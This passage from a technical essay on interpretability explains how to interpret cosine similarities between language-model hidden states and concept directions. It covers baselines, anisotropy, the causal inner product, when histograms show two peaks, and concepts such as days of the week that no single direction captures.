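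A large mean activation also narrows the spread of cosines, because only the other 20% of the squared length varies between tokens. If the participation ratio is 50, the standard deviation falls from 0.14 to about 0.06, and most tokens have cosines between 0.14 and 0.39 whether or not the text is polite. In this example, a cosine of 0.05 would be about 3.5 standard deviations below the average token's cosine, even though it was 3.2 standard deviations above the average for random directions.

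A direction computed from hidden states can include part of their mean, $m$. The average hidden state of polite texts, with nothing subtracted, points mostly along $m$. Using a difference in means removes most of this component. But if the hidden states of polite texts have 5% larger norms on average, the difference still contains about 5% of $m$, which can be large compared with a small concept component.

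Even a random direction has a small cosine with the mean, perhaps 0.02, which shifts the scores of all tokens in the same direction. A histogram of 10,000 tokens scored against one random direction is therefore not centred exactly at zero, and its width is not $1/\sqrt{d}$. To estimate the null distribution, a researcher has to draw many random directions.

The usual remedy for a shared mean is centring, or subtracting $m$ from every hidden state before computing the cosine. The average projection on any direction is then zero. Yao and colleagues note that, with centring, the cosine also doesn't change if every hidden state is shifted by the same vector. But centring doesn't remove the dominant directions of variation, so the spread is still about $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$.

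The result of centring depends on which texts are used to compute the mean. Suppose that politeness adds 1 to the projection of a hidden state and nothing else changes. If half of the reference texts are polite, polite texts have a centred projection of +0.5 and other texts −0.5. If 90% are polite, the figures become +0.1 and −0.9. The gap between the groups is still 1, but polite texts now score near zero, because zero marks the average of the reference texts rather than the absence of politeness.

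Centring is also in tension with the normalization argument for using the cosine, because the model divides by the activation's full length, including the shared mean. An uncentred cosine is therefore closer to what the next block receives, while a centred one makes texts easier to compare. Reporting both takes almost no extra work.

### Why the coordinates matter

Rescaling individual coordinates can affect cosines even more than centring does, and can reverse which of two hidden states scores higher. For example, the hidden states (4, 1) and (1, 3) have cosines of 0.86 and 0.89 with the concept direction (1, 1), so the second scores higher. Tripling the first coordinate of all three vectors changes the direction to (3, 1) and the hidden states to (12, 1) and (3, 3). The cosines become 0.97 and 0.89, so the first hidden state now scores higher. A linear probe could keep its original ranking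 of the two, because its weights can compensate for the rescaling.

Rotating or uniformly scaling the activations changes neither the cosine nor the participation ratio, but stretching some directions more than others can change both. The null distribution derived from the participation ratio therefore also depends on the coordinates. However, no invertible linear map, with or without a shift, changes whether some linear function with an offset can recover a concept.

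Yao and colleagues propose judging a claim's strength by the largest group of coordinate changes that leaves it true. By this measure, "a linear rule detects politeness with 95% accuracy" is a stronger claim than "polite texts have an average cosine of 0.3 with this direction". They agree that the angles in a trained model are facts, since the model has one actual set of weights, but argue that these facts concern only that set of weights. Anyone making a broader claim should show that the angles stay the same when the model is retrained from a different random start.

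Normalization gives a further reason not to treat all coordinate systems for the residual stream as equally good. It divides by the ordinary length, and stretching the stream along some directions changes that length by different factors for different hidden states. Adjusting the weight matrices generally can't undo this. The architecture therefore gives some reason to prefer the ordinary cosine, although small angles don't necessarily correspond to similar meanings.

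### The causal inner product

At the model's output, the coordinates are much less constrained. Park and colleagues start from the formula that turns a final vector $\lambda(x)$, computed from the text $x$, into a probability for each next token $y$:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\!\big(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\big),$$

where $\gamma(y)$ is the unembedding vector of $y$. Multiplying every $\gamma(y)$ by an invertible matrix $A$, and every $\lambda(x)$ by the inverse transpose of $A$, leaves all the dot products and hence all the probabilities unchanged. The training objective depends only on these probabilities, so it can't favour one version over another. Yet the cosine between two differences of unembedding vectors, such as "queen" minus "king" and "roi" minus "king", can change a great deal.

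Park and colleagues therefore look for a different dot product, one that gives zero for any two concepts that can vary freely of each other. They call such concepts causally separable. Language and gender are an example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because the same word can't make both changes at once. They assume that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, knowing one of two separable concepts tells you nothing about the other. This leads to what they call the causal inner product,

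$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, v .$$

The inverse covariance gives less weight to directions along which the vocabulary varies a lot. Using it is equivalent to whitening the space, which rescales it until the vocabulary varies equally in all directions, and then taking the ordinary dot product. Whitening raises the participation ratio of the unembedding vectors to $d$, so the spread of cosines between random word vectors returns to about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Other formulas also meet the condition, because it leaves $d$ parameters free. Park and colleagues set these to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing them.

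"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested whether 27 concepts are linearly encoded in LLaMA-2-7B, a model from 2023. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs, such as "actor" and "actress" for gender. For every pair, the paper computed the concept direction from the other pairs only and projected the difference between the two words onto it. It also projected the differences between 100,000 random pairs of words. The concept pairs had clearly larger projections than the random pairs for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part ("bus" and "seats").

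Park and colleagues also computed the causal inner product between pairs of concept directions. Most values were close to zero, and the larger ones were mainly between related concepts, such as different verb forms or pairs of languages. To their surprise, the ordinary dot product gave broadly similar results in LLaMA-2, although the direction from frequent to infrequent words overlapped with those of many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, the causal inner product still reflected how the concepts were related, but the ordinary dot product didn't at all.

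### Random concepts are nearly orthogonal too

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) argues that we should expect values near zero anyway. It mainly criticizes a follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), which extends the method to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal". The follow-up predicts, among other things, that the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal".

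Golechha and colleagues ran the follow-up's code on new lists of words. Five nonsense categories, each made up of about 100 unrelated objects, showed the same orthogonality as the animals. So did a list of emotions, where the vectors for joy were orthogonal to those for sadness. They also got the same geometry when they replaced the trained unembedding matrix with random numbers.

Golechha and colleagues attribute this to whitening and the number of dimensions. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all its token vectors exactly orthogonal, and any invented system of categories would then satisfy the predictions. Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions and many more tokens, so its whitened token vectors are only approximately orthogonal. But even random vectors in 2,048 dimensions typically have cosines with a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{2048} \approx 0.022$. They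 argue that an inner product between concepts would have to be clearly smaller than this to count as evidence.

The results for the nonsense categories and the random matrix are a very strong argument that near-orthogonality is weak evidence about what a model has learned. The emotion results are less convincing. Golechha and colleagues expect opposites to point in opposite directions, but joy and sadness are both emotions and appear in similar sentences, so it isn't obvious what their cosine should be.

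The objection doesn't apply to the comparison with 100,000 random word pairs. If a concept had no common direction, a new word pair should be nearly orthogonal to the average of the others, because the space has so many dimensions. Park and colleagues found the opposite for 26 of 27 concepts, and the test failed for things and their parts, so it doesn't succeed automatically. High dimension alone doesn't explain the large products between related concepts either. In general, when almost everything is nearly orthogonal by default, only cosines far from zero are informative.

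Random word pairs are still a lenient baseline, since they differ in many ways at once. About 90% of LLaMA-2's training text was English, so most French words were probably rarer in training than their English translations. A direction that tracked only rarity would also separate English–French pairs from random ones. A stricter comparison would use pairs of English words with the same gap in frequency.

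*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison in three newer models, Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B, using all 28 pairings of eight European languages and three other concepts. Differences between random words had an average projection near zero, while differences between translations had mostly positive projections. The result was clear for English and French and weaker for close relatives such as Dutch and Swedish. This workshop paper covers only Germanic and Romance languages and single-token words, but it suggests that the surviving part of the 2023 result was not specific to LLaMA-2.

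Marinov and colleagues concede that whitening alone can make most directions nearly orthogonal. They therefore look at the pairs of directions that are not orthogonal, and report that these follow known relationships between languages. However, some overlap is unavoidable when two directions have a language in common. If each language had its own vector, all of equal length and orthogonal to each other, the cosine between English-to-French and English-to-German would be exactly 0.5, because both subtract the vector for English. The fair baseline for those two directions is therefore 0.5, and only directions without a common language should be compared with zero.

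They also found that languages of one family form the corners of a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, and took this as a sign of hierarchy. The objection fully applies here, because Golechha and colleagues also got simplices from nonsense categories.

It is less clear whether the particular directions in the causal inner product matter, or whether any similar rescaling would do. Acharya and colleagues tested this by transferring concept directions between languages. They fitted a rotation that aligned the two languages' vectors, applied it to a concept direction from the first language, and measured its cosine with the second language's own direction. Whitening before the rotation improved on the rotation alone in 50.3% of cases. When they replaced the covariance matrices with ones that had the real eigenvalues but random axes, whitening improved on the rotation alone in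 51.0% of cases. The real axes gave no detectable advantage, but this is weak evidence that the axes don't matter, because a 50.3% success rate means that whitening didn't help even with the real ones.

The case for the causal inner product is even weaker when the cosine test is applied to hidden states. Park and colleagues say that they do not address the activations of intermediate layers, where most cosine tests are done. In four models, Acharya and colleagues found that concept directions built from unembedding vectors tend to align with the high-variance directions of the vocabulary, and they found the opposite for directions built from hidden states. A rescaling that suits unembedding vectors may therefore not suit hidden states.

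### Choosing a baseline

Researchers can estimate a null distribution by changing one part of the test and keeping the rest the same. There are four common ways to do this, which researchers can use to answer different questions.

| Baseline | What changes | What a score above it suggests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | the direction | the direction is not arbitrary | structure that all hidden states share |
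| Shuffled labels | the labels behind the direction | the labels matter | other differences between the two classes |
| Unrelated concepts | the concept behind the direction | the direction is specific to the concept | related concepts that nobody tried |
| Matched texts | the texts being scored | the cosine responds to the concept | differences left over after matching |

Random directions are easy to generate but are nearly always too weak a baseline. They are still useful for checking code, because their cosines with any fixed hidden state should have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$.

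Shuffled labels provide a much better minimum. The researcher reassigns the labels of the training texts at random, rebuilds the direction by the same method, scores the held-out texts, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If 4 of the 1,000 shuffled directions do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.005. This procedure accounts for the participation ratio, the shared mean and the choice of method without modelling them. With paired texts, the researcher should swap labels within pairs and keep the same label for all the tokens of one text. The nonsense categories of Golechha and colleagues similarly keep the whole procedure and remove only the meaning. But shuffling can't reveal that polite texts are longer than rude ones, because it breaks the labels' link with length as well as with politeness.

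Comparing with other concepts helps with that problem, as long as they are somewhat related to the one being tested. Park and colleagues scored passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia along two directions. French-to-Spanish separated the passages and male-to-female did not, which looks like good evidence that the first direction is specific to those languages. Marinov and colleagues repeated this in Qwen3-4B with more directions. Male-to-female again failed to separate the passages, but Italian-to-Portuguese, which involves neither French nor Spanish, separated them to some extent. Testing only male-to-female would therefore have made the French-to-Spanish direction look more specific than it was.

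A matched-text comparison keeps the direction fixed and compares texts that have the concept with similar texts that lack it. Both sets share the same mean vector, so its contribution largely cancels if their hidden states have similar lengths. In the example with a baseline of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.06, suppose polite texts have an average cosine of 0.31. Compared with random directions, this is almost 20 standard deviations above zero. But if matched texts without politeness average 0.27, the two groups differ by only about 0.6 standard deviations. The AUC is then about 0.67, so a polite text would score below a matched one roughly a third of the time.

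## What two-peaked and diffuse distributions imply

Researchers usually interpret a cosine histogram by assuming that each text either has the concept or lacks it, and that a model which encodes the concept linearly adds the same vector to the hidden state whenever the concept is present. Adding that vector would raise the cosine by about the same amount each time, so the scores would fall into two groups and the histogram would have two peaks. Under this interpretation, a diffuse distribution, meaning a broad one with a single peak and no visible gap, is evidence against a linear encoding.

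To see where this can go wrong, write the score of hidden state $i$ as

$$s_i = b + \beta c_i + e_i ,$$

where $c_i$ is the value of the concept, $\beta$ is how strongly the model writes it along the direction, $b$ is a baseline, and the noise $e_i$ is everything else in the hidden state that affects the score. (This is exact for a projection. It is a good approximation for a cosine if the cosines are small and the hidden states have similar lengths.) Whether a linear rule can recover the concept depends on how large $\beta$ is compared with the noise. The shape of the histogram also depends on how the values $c_i$ are distributed, and that is mostly a fact about the texts, not the model.

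### How far apart two groups must be

Suppose that half the hidden states have the concept ($c = 1$) and half lack it ($c = 0$), and that the noise is normal with the same standard deviation in both groups. Call the gap between the group means, measured in standard deviations, $d$. A short proof in *Analysis of the maximal posterior partition* (2016) shows that the combined distribution has two peaks if $d$ is greater than 2. With means at $-a$ and $a$ and a standard deviation of 1, the density $g$ curves at the midpoint by

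$$g''(0) = \frac{(a^2 - 1)\,e^{-a^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}} .$$

This is positive, so there is a valley, exactly when $a$ is greater than 1, because a normal curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its centre and upwards beyond that. If the midpoint is less than one standard deviation from both means, both curves bend downwards there and their sum has a single hump.

A gap of 2 is already large for most classification problems. The difference between a random score with the concept and a random score without it has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so the AUC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a gap of exactly 2, the distribution has one peak, yet the AUC is 0.92. In the earlier example, where cosines had a standard deviation of 0.06, two equal groups would produce a second peak only if their mean cosines were more than 0.12 apart.

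Even above the threshold, the valley can be hard to see. At a gap of 2.5 standard deviations, it is only 13% lower than the peaks, and distinguishing it from chance variation takes thousands of independent scores. Unequal spreads raise the threshold. If the scores with the concept are twice as spread out as those without it, the gap must exceed about 2.4 times the smaller standard deviation, and even then two peaks appear only for some proportions of the two groups.

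### Rare concepts

Most concepts are absent from most text, and this makes a second peak much less likely. For two normal groups with equal spread, Ray and Lindsay (2005), in *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures*, show that two peaks require a gap above 2 and also a share $p$ of the concept that lies between two bounds. Setting the slope of the density to zero gives the lower bound:

$$p_{\min} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{d-x}{x}\, e^{\,dx - d^2/2}}, \qquad x = \frac{d + \sqrt{d^2-4}}{2} .$$

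The upper bound is $1 - p_{\min}$. The values below come from this formula and the one for the AUC.

| Gap in standard deviations | AUC | Smallest share that gives two peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | none |
| 2.5 | 0.96 | 38% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 19% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 0.02% |

Suppose that 1% of tokens have the concept and the gap is 4. The histogram has no second peak, only a slightly heavier right tail, but the AUC is 0.998. Flagging every token more than 3 standard deviations above the concept-free mean would catch 84% of the tokens with the concept, and 86% of the flagged tokens would have it. Most people would call that a good detector, although the histogram makes it look like a bad one.

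Raising the share to 2% creates a second peak, but it is only about 3% higher than the valley beside it, which is too small to notice. In a histogram of 10,000 tokens with bins a quarter of a standard deviation wide, the peak and the valley would each have about 20 tokens per bin, and chance alone moves such counts by 4 or 5. *Inference via the Skewness-Kurtosis Set* (2023) gives a more practical rule by proving that there are two peaks whenever the smaller group's share is at least $e^{-d^2/8}$. Under this condition, the density at each group's mean is at least as high as the density halfway between the means. For a gap of 4, the rule requires a share of 13.5%, which is ten times the true minimum, and at that share the second peak is easy to see.

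Researchers often don't think about what share of their texts express the concept. Writing 500 polite texts and 500 rude ones sets the share to 50%, whereas politeness might appear in a few percent of ordinary web text. The same direction in the same model could then give two clear peaks on the researcher's texts and one hump on the web text. The AUC does not depend on the share.

### Graded concepts

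The argument also assumes that a concept is either present or absent. Many concepts come in degrees, and a perfect linear encoding of such a concept should produce a diffuse distribution. If the sentiment of a set of reviews follows a bell curve and the model encodes it without noise, the scores follow the same bell curve. A linear rule then recovers the sentiment of every review exactly, even though the histogram has one peak.

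The same can happen when the degrees are distinct steps. *Introduction to finite mixtures* (2017) gives an example with five normal groups with means at 0, 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6, a standard deviation of 0.6, and shares of 10%, 20%, 30%, 30% and 10%. The distribution has three peaks, but a sample of 1,000 draws looks like a single cluster. If the five groups were one-star to five-star reviews scored along a sentiment direction, neighbouring ratings would be 2.5 standard deviations apart, and the score would rank a four-star review above a three-star one 96% of the time. The correlation between score and rating would be 0.94. But a researcher who expected two peaks would probably conclude that the model does not encode sentiment along this direction.

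Graded concepts can also produce two peaks if the researcher leaves out intermediate examples. Suppose sentiment has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the model encodes it with a strength of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Across all texts, the scores have a single peak. But researchers often collect only clearly positive and clearly negative texts, because those are easier to label. If they keep only texts more than one standard deviation from neutral, the two groups' mean scores are about 4.5 within-group standard deviations apart, and the histogram has two clean peaks with almost nothing between them. The selection produces this gap, so the peaks don't show that the model represents sentiment as binary, although they do show that the direction tracks sentiment.

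### Weak signals at most tokens, and signals along other directions

The strength $\beta$ can vary between hidden states. Labels usually apply to whole texts, while scores come from tokens, and many tokens in a polite letter have little to do with politeness. Suppose only a fifth of the tokens in polite texts carry the signal, and these score 3 standard deviations higher than the rest. If half of all tokens come from polite texts, 10% of all tokens carry the signal, which is too few to produce a second peak at that gap. Labelling every token by its text also lowers the AUC from 0.98, its value for the tokens that carry the signal, to about 0.60, because four out of five tokens labelled polite score no higher than tokens from other texts.

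The other assumption about strength is that the model stores the concept along the direction being tested. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that the directions for reading and storing a concept, which differed somewhat in the earlier cat example, can be almost orthogonal. It also proves that a model can store two features in almost the same direction. Suppose, for example, that a model stores one concept as (1, 0) and another as (0.99, 0.14). A probe that reads the first and ignores the second must point close to the direction (1, −7), whose cosine with the first concept's storage vector is only 0.14. If a researcher computes cosines with that storage vector instead, the second concept raises them almost as much as the first does. The histogram could then have two peaks because of a concept the researcher never considered.

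This example is only a limited concern because its probe is about seven times as long as the vectors it reads, so it also magnifies any noise in the hidden state. The same paper shows that if the storage and probe vectors all have lengths close to 1, each concept's two directions must nearly agree, and different concepts must have nearly orthogonal directions. Whether real models come close to meeting that condition is an empirical question. A concept may also need more than one direction, as the days of the week do.

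### Two peaks from something else

Two groups of scores need not differ in the concept. Any property that splits the texts or tokens in two, such as language, can produce them if it affects the score enough. Suppose the average English and French hidden states are 30 units apart, and the direction from the English average to the French one has a cosine of 0.1 with a politeness direction. French texts then project 3 units further onto the politeness direction on average. If the projections within each language have a standard deviation of 1, a dataset that is half English and half French gives two peaks, even if every text is equally polite.

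This concern arises in practice with the French and Spanish Wikipedia passages that Marinov and colleagues scored. The passages partly separated along the Italian-to-Portuguese direction but mostly overlapped along the German-to-English direction. The separation was therefore not a general effect of mixing languages, and it would have been hard to predict without trying both directions.

Format may matter even more when a model handles images as well as text. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) scored concepts learned from the embeddings of four such models on a scale from 0 (active only for text) to 1 (active only for images). In all four models, most concepts scored near 0 or 1. Weighting the concepts by energy, so that the most important ones counted for more, made the two peaks more pronounced. The scores describe concepts, not hidden states,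 but they make it likely that many directions in such a model partly separate images from text.

Topic can also produce two peaks if, say, the polite texts are mostly customer-service emails. Token type can produce two peaks in the cosines even if hidden states differ only in length. Suppose every token has a projection of 5 on the direction, but hidden states have length 50 for words and 100 for punctuation marks. The cosines are then 0.10 for words and 0.05 for punctuation, so the histogram has two peaks if the noise is small. And if a few long conversations supply most of the tokens, each conversation can form its own peak.

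### The LatentLens histograms

*LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reports two-peaked cosine distributions in a setting close to the cosine test. In the language models it studied, a vision encoder turns an image into a grid of vectors, and a small network converts these into "visual tokens" that the language model processes like text tokens. Krojer and colleagues compared each visual token's hidden state with about 2.5 million text hidden states per layer, taken from image captions, and used the words with the highest cosines to describe what the token encodes. GPT-5 then judged whether at least one of the five closest words fitted that part of the image, and it agreed with human annotators 84% of the time.

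Krojer and colleagues plotted the cosine similarity between each visual token at layer 16 and its closest text vector. When the language models LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2-7B were paired with the vision encoder CLIP, their distributions had two distinct peaks, one at about 0.15 to 0.2 and the other at about 0.35 to 0.4. Models paired with another encoder, SigLIP, tended to have one peak. Krojer and colleagues suggest that the visual tokens may fall into two categories, one that aligns well with text and one that doesn't, and that these could correspond to important content and background.

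The scores show that some visual tokens are closer to the stored text than others, but it is less clear that the tokens form two kinds. Each score is a maximum over millions of vectors, and different visual tokens have different closest vectors, so the peaks can't show that the model encodes "important content" along any one direction. An image region may also score low because the captions contain little or nothing that describes it. For example, caption writers describe dogs and buses more often than patches of blank wall.

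The idea that the two groups of tokens correspond to content and background has some informal support. In an account of how the project developed, the first author recalls that tokens without a sensible description were often in unimportant background regions, though this was with an earlier method and a different model, OLMo-7B with CLIP. A direct test would be to have people label image regions as content or background and then compare the two groups' cosines. Checking the lengths of the hidden states would also help, because the visual tokens in LLaMA3 and Qwen2 include extreme outliers, with lengths above 100,000 in some combinations. If the low-scoring tokens were mostly outliers, background would be a less convincing explanation.

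The number of peaks was also a poor guide to whether the visual tokens had sensible descriptions. SigLIP models tended to have a single peak, but GPT-5 judged 74% of visual tokens interpretable in Qwen2 with SigLIP, averaged over layers. A single peak in the SigLIP models therefore did not mean that their tokens lacked alignment with text. For almost all of the nine combinations of language model and encoder, between 60% and 85% of visual tokens were judged interpretable across layers.

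An older finding also has two peaks, but in a different quantity. *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a list of directions such that each activation is a sum of only a few of them. The post compared a list of 1,024 directions with a list of 8,192, both learned from the same 128-dimensional activations of a tiny language model. For each direction in the shorter list, it took the highest cosine with any direction in the longer one. These values had peaks near 0.3 and near 1. Each value belongs to a learned direction, so the peaks separate directions that appeared in both lists from those that did not, and they don't show which texts have a concept.

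The lower peak closely matched what random vectors produce. A random cosine in 128 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the largest of 8,192 such values is typically a little over 0.3. So a maximum cosine of 0.3, which sounds meaningful, was the chance level. The unmatched directions could be noise or real features that the longer list missed, and the post does not determine which.

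For LatentLens, the same calculation with LLaMA3's 4,096 dimensions and 2.5 million random vectors gives a highest cosine of about 0.08, well below the lower peak. However, anisotropy raises the chance level for real hidden states by an unknown amount. Testing whether the lower peak is above chance would require comparing the visual tokens with text vectors from the same layer that are unrelated to the images.

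### Statistical tests for two groups

Instead of judging by eye, researchers can use Hartigan's dip test to check whether the scores have more than one peak. The test compares the cumulative distribution of the scores, which gives the share of scores at or below each value, with the closest cumulative distribution of any single-peaked distribution. The "dip" is the largest vertical distance between the two curves. To get a p-value, researchers compare the dip with those of random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution, the standard worst case among single-peaked distributions. The test assumes that the scores are independent but makes no assumption about the shape of the groups.

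A small p-value in the dip test is evidence of more than one peak, but a large p-value is not evidence of a single group, because two groups can form one peak. This happens in all the examples above with a gap of 2 or less, and also at a gap of 4 when only 1% of tokens have the concept.

The main alternative is to fit a Gaussian mixture. The researcher fits one normal distribution to the scores, then a weighted sum of two, and checks whether the sum fits well enough to justify its extra parameters. A common criterion is BIC, which is $k \ln n - 2\ln L$ for a model with $k$ parameters, $n$ scores and a maximum likelihood of $L$. Lower values are better. With 10,000 independent scores and the 1% concept, moving from one normal to two adds about 28 to the penalty term but lowers $-2\ln L$ by several hundred, so BIC clearly favours two groups, which the dip test fails to detect.

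This sensitivity comes from assuming that each group is normal. If the scores form a single group with a long right tail, two normals will also fit better than one, and BIC will favor two groups when there is only one. Ray and Lindsay note that a population that fits two normal groups but has only one peak could also be a single group that isn't normal, and they suggest investigating further to decide between these explanations. *Introduction to finite mixtures* explains more generally that the number of peaks need not match the number of groups. Three groups can produce one peak, and a single group can have several if its distribution isn't normal.

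Counting clusters in a two-dimensional plot of the hidden states is no safer. Two normal groups never produce more than two peaks along a single direction, but they can produce three in two dimensions. Ray and Lindsay construct an example from two elongated groups at right angles, with the third peak forming where they cross. *Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures* (2017) includes a case where three groups produce four peaks.

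The dip test and the mixture comparison can at best show that the scores come from two groups. They don't use the labels, so they can't show that the groups differ in the concept.

### Separating the scores by label

If half the texts are polite and politeness raises the score by 3 standard deviations, the pooled histogram has two equal peaks. The histogram would be identical if half the texts were French and being French, rather than politeness, raised the score by that amount. Plotting polite and other texts separately distinguishes the two cases. Each label has one peak if politeness raises the score, whereas both labels have both peaks if being French raises it and French is equally common among polite and other texts.

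Separate distributions are also informative when neither has a gap. In Marinov and colleagues' comparison with random word pairs, male and female words separated cleanly from the random ones, most language pairs separated partially, and closely related languages overlapped much more but were still distinguishable from chance. A yes-or-no test based on peaks would have missed the difference between partial separation and none.

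The AUC summarises such a comparison in one number. It doesn't depend on how common the concept is, on any assumption about the shape of the distributions, or on where the researcher draws a cut-off. But it can be misleading if something else varies with the label. Suppose that politeness has no effect on the score and French raises it by 3 standard deviations, but 80% of the polite texts are French compared with 20% of the others. The AUC for politeness is then 0.79 overall but 0.5 within each language. Researchers should therefore report the AUC within each language, format, topic and token type that might matter, as well as overall.

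For a graded concept, a dose–response plot is more useful. People rate how strongly each text expresses the concept, and the researcher plots the average score at each rating. If the model encodes the concept linearly and the ratings are evenly spaced, the points lie on a straight line. Ratings are rarely evenly spaced. For example, the step from four stars to five may be larger than the step from three to four. The score should therefore rise with each rating, but a slight bend is only weak evidence against linear encoding. If the score stays flat and then jumps between two neighbouring ratings, the model is more likely to encode a yes-or-no version of the concept.

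Projections suit this plot better than cosines, because a cosine doesn't grow in proportion to the concept's component, even when the encoding is perfectly linear. Suppose the rest of the hidden state has length 50. Doubling the component from 2 to 4 doubles the cosine from 0.04 to 0.08, but doubling it from 25 to 50 raises the cosine only from 0.45 to 0.71, because the component now makes up much of the hidden state's total length. This distortion is negligible at the small cosines most studies report.

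The table lists the main explanations for each shape, with a check for each. All the checks need scores from texts that weren't used to build the direction.

| Shape | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Two peaks | The model encodes a concept that is present or absent | Plot each label separately; each peak should belong to one label |
| Two peaks | Language, format, topic or token type | Compute the AUC within each language, format, topic and token type |
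| Two peaks | Different lengths of hidden state | Plot projections and lengths as well as cosines |
| Two peaks | A graded concept with the middle cases left out | Add texts that express the concept moderately |
| Two peaks | A few conversations that supply most of the tokens | Plot one average score per conversation |
| One peak with a long tail | A rare concept | Label the tokens in the tail and a random sample of the rest |
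| One peak with a long tail | A single skewed group | Check whether the tail differs from the rest in the concept |
| One broad peak | A graded concept | Plot the average projection at each rating |
| One broad peak | A real gap of less than about 2 standard deviations | Compute the AUC |
| One broad peak | A signal at only some tokens | Label tokens instead of whole texts |
| One broad peak | An encoding along another direction, or along several | Train a linear probe at the same layer |
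| One broad peak | A direction whose meaning reverses between conversation turns | Plot each turn separately |
| One broad peak | No linear encoding at this layer | See whether well-trained probes also stay near an AUC of 0.5 |

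## Concepts that no single direction captures

A cosine test can fail even when the hidden states hold all the information about a concept in an orderly form. Sometimes the proposed vector is wrong, and a linear probe at the same layer finds a better one. In other cases, no single direction captures the concept. The researcher may have defined the concept in terms the model doesn't use, the concept may occupy several dimensions, or its values may lie along a curve. The model may also add a fixed vector for the concept that no linear rule can separate from the rest of the hidden state.

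### A concept the model encodes in other terms

Piece color in the small Othello model is the standard example of a badly framed concept. Linear probes are far more accurate when they classify pieces as "mine" or "yours" than as black or white. "Mine" means the pieces of the player about to move, so a black piece is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's.

To see why this defeats the test, suppose a piece on a given square adds 1 to the projection on some direction if it belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") and subtracts 1 if it belongs to the opponent ("yours"). Black pieces then score +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, and white pieces do the reverse. If both players have equally many turns, each color averages zero, so the difference in means between the colors is also zero. Scores along the "mine" direction would have two clean peaks, but each color would be split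 evenly between them, so the AUC for color would be 0.5.

A straight line can't fully separate black pieces from white ones even if the model also encodes whose turn it is. The four combinations of owner and turn form the corners of a square, with the black pieces at two opposite corners. A line can put at most three corners on the correct side, which gives 75% accuracy if the combinations are equally common. The 62–75% that Lee and colleagues report for black against white is consistent with this ceiling, although real games won't contain the four combinations equally often.

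Splitting the positions by whose turn it is would have revealed the problem, because the AUC for color along the "mine" direction would be close to 1 on black's turns and close to 0 on white's. An AUC far below 0.5 within a group is as informative as one far above it, because both mean the direction separates the classes.

Researchers still run into this problem with much larger models. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. They first tried probes and made little progress. In hindsight, they think they were probing for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of line position and line width. They found better candidates by looking at features that a sparse dictionary had learned without labels.

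There is no general method for finding the right framing, but it helps to ask which version of a concept would be useful for predicting the next token. In Othello, the legal moves depend on which pieces belong to the player about to move, so ownership is more useful than color.

### Days on a circle

The test can fail on concepts with several dimensions even when the researcher has framed them correctly. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, with neighboring days 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart. Within the plane of the circle, the cosines with the Monday direction are 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday.

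Six of the seven days share their score on the Monday direction with another day, so guessing the day from that score alone is right at most four times in seven, even without noise. Adding the projection on the perpendicular direction is enough to identify every day. For example, a hidden state with a projection of −0.22 on the Monday direction and 0.97 on the perpendicular one lies at 103 degrees, which is Wednesday.

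The cosines are smaller for whole hidden states, which contain much more than the day. If the plane holds 4% of the squared length, they shrink to 0.20, 0.12, −0.04 and −0.18. If the days are equally common and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.06, the histogram has one hump near 0.14 and a wide, flat one below zero. Two-thirds of the upper hump would be Tuesdays and Sundays, though a researcher might take it for Monday.

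This encoding is linear under the formal definition if the correct answer is a pair of coordinates, because a matrix with two rows recovers them exactly. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* accepts this sense of "linear", and its title means only that one dimension is not always enough. Whether the encoding is linear for a yes-or-no question depends on the question. A straight line can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest.

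A place has a latitude and a longitude, but these are probably better described as two separate concepts than as one two-dimensional concept. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* therefore calls a concept irreducible only if no rotation and shift of the coordinates splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into two parts that never occur together. Dog breeds are an example of the second kind of split, since a text that names one breed usually doesn't name another.

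The paper tests for independence by rotating the plane through many angles and estimating how much one coordinate reveals about the other. On a circle, no rotation makes the coordinates independent, because knowing one always narrows the other down to two values. The paper also looks for parts that never occur together by searching for a narrow band that contains an unusually large share of the points. GPT-2's representation of the days of the week looked harder to split on both tests than typical groups of features.

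### Scoring a subspace

The natural replacement for the cosine is the share of a hidden state's length that lies in a subspace. If the columns of $U$ are $k$ perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace, the score is

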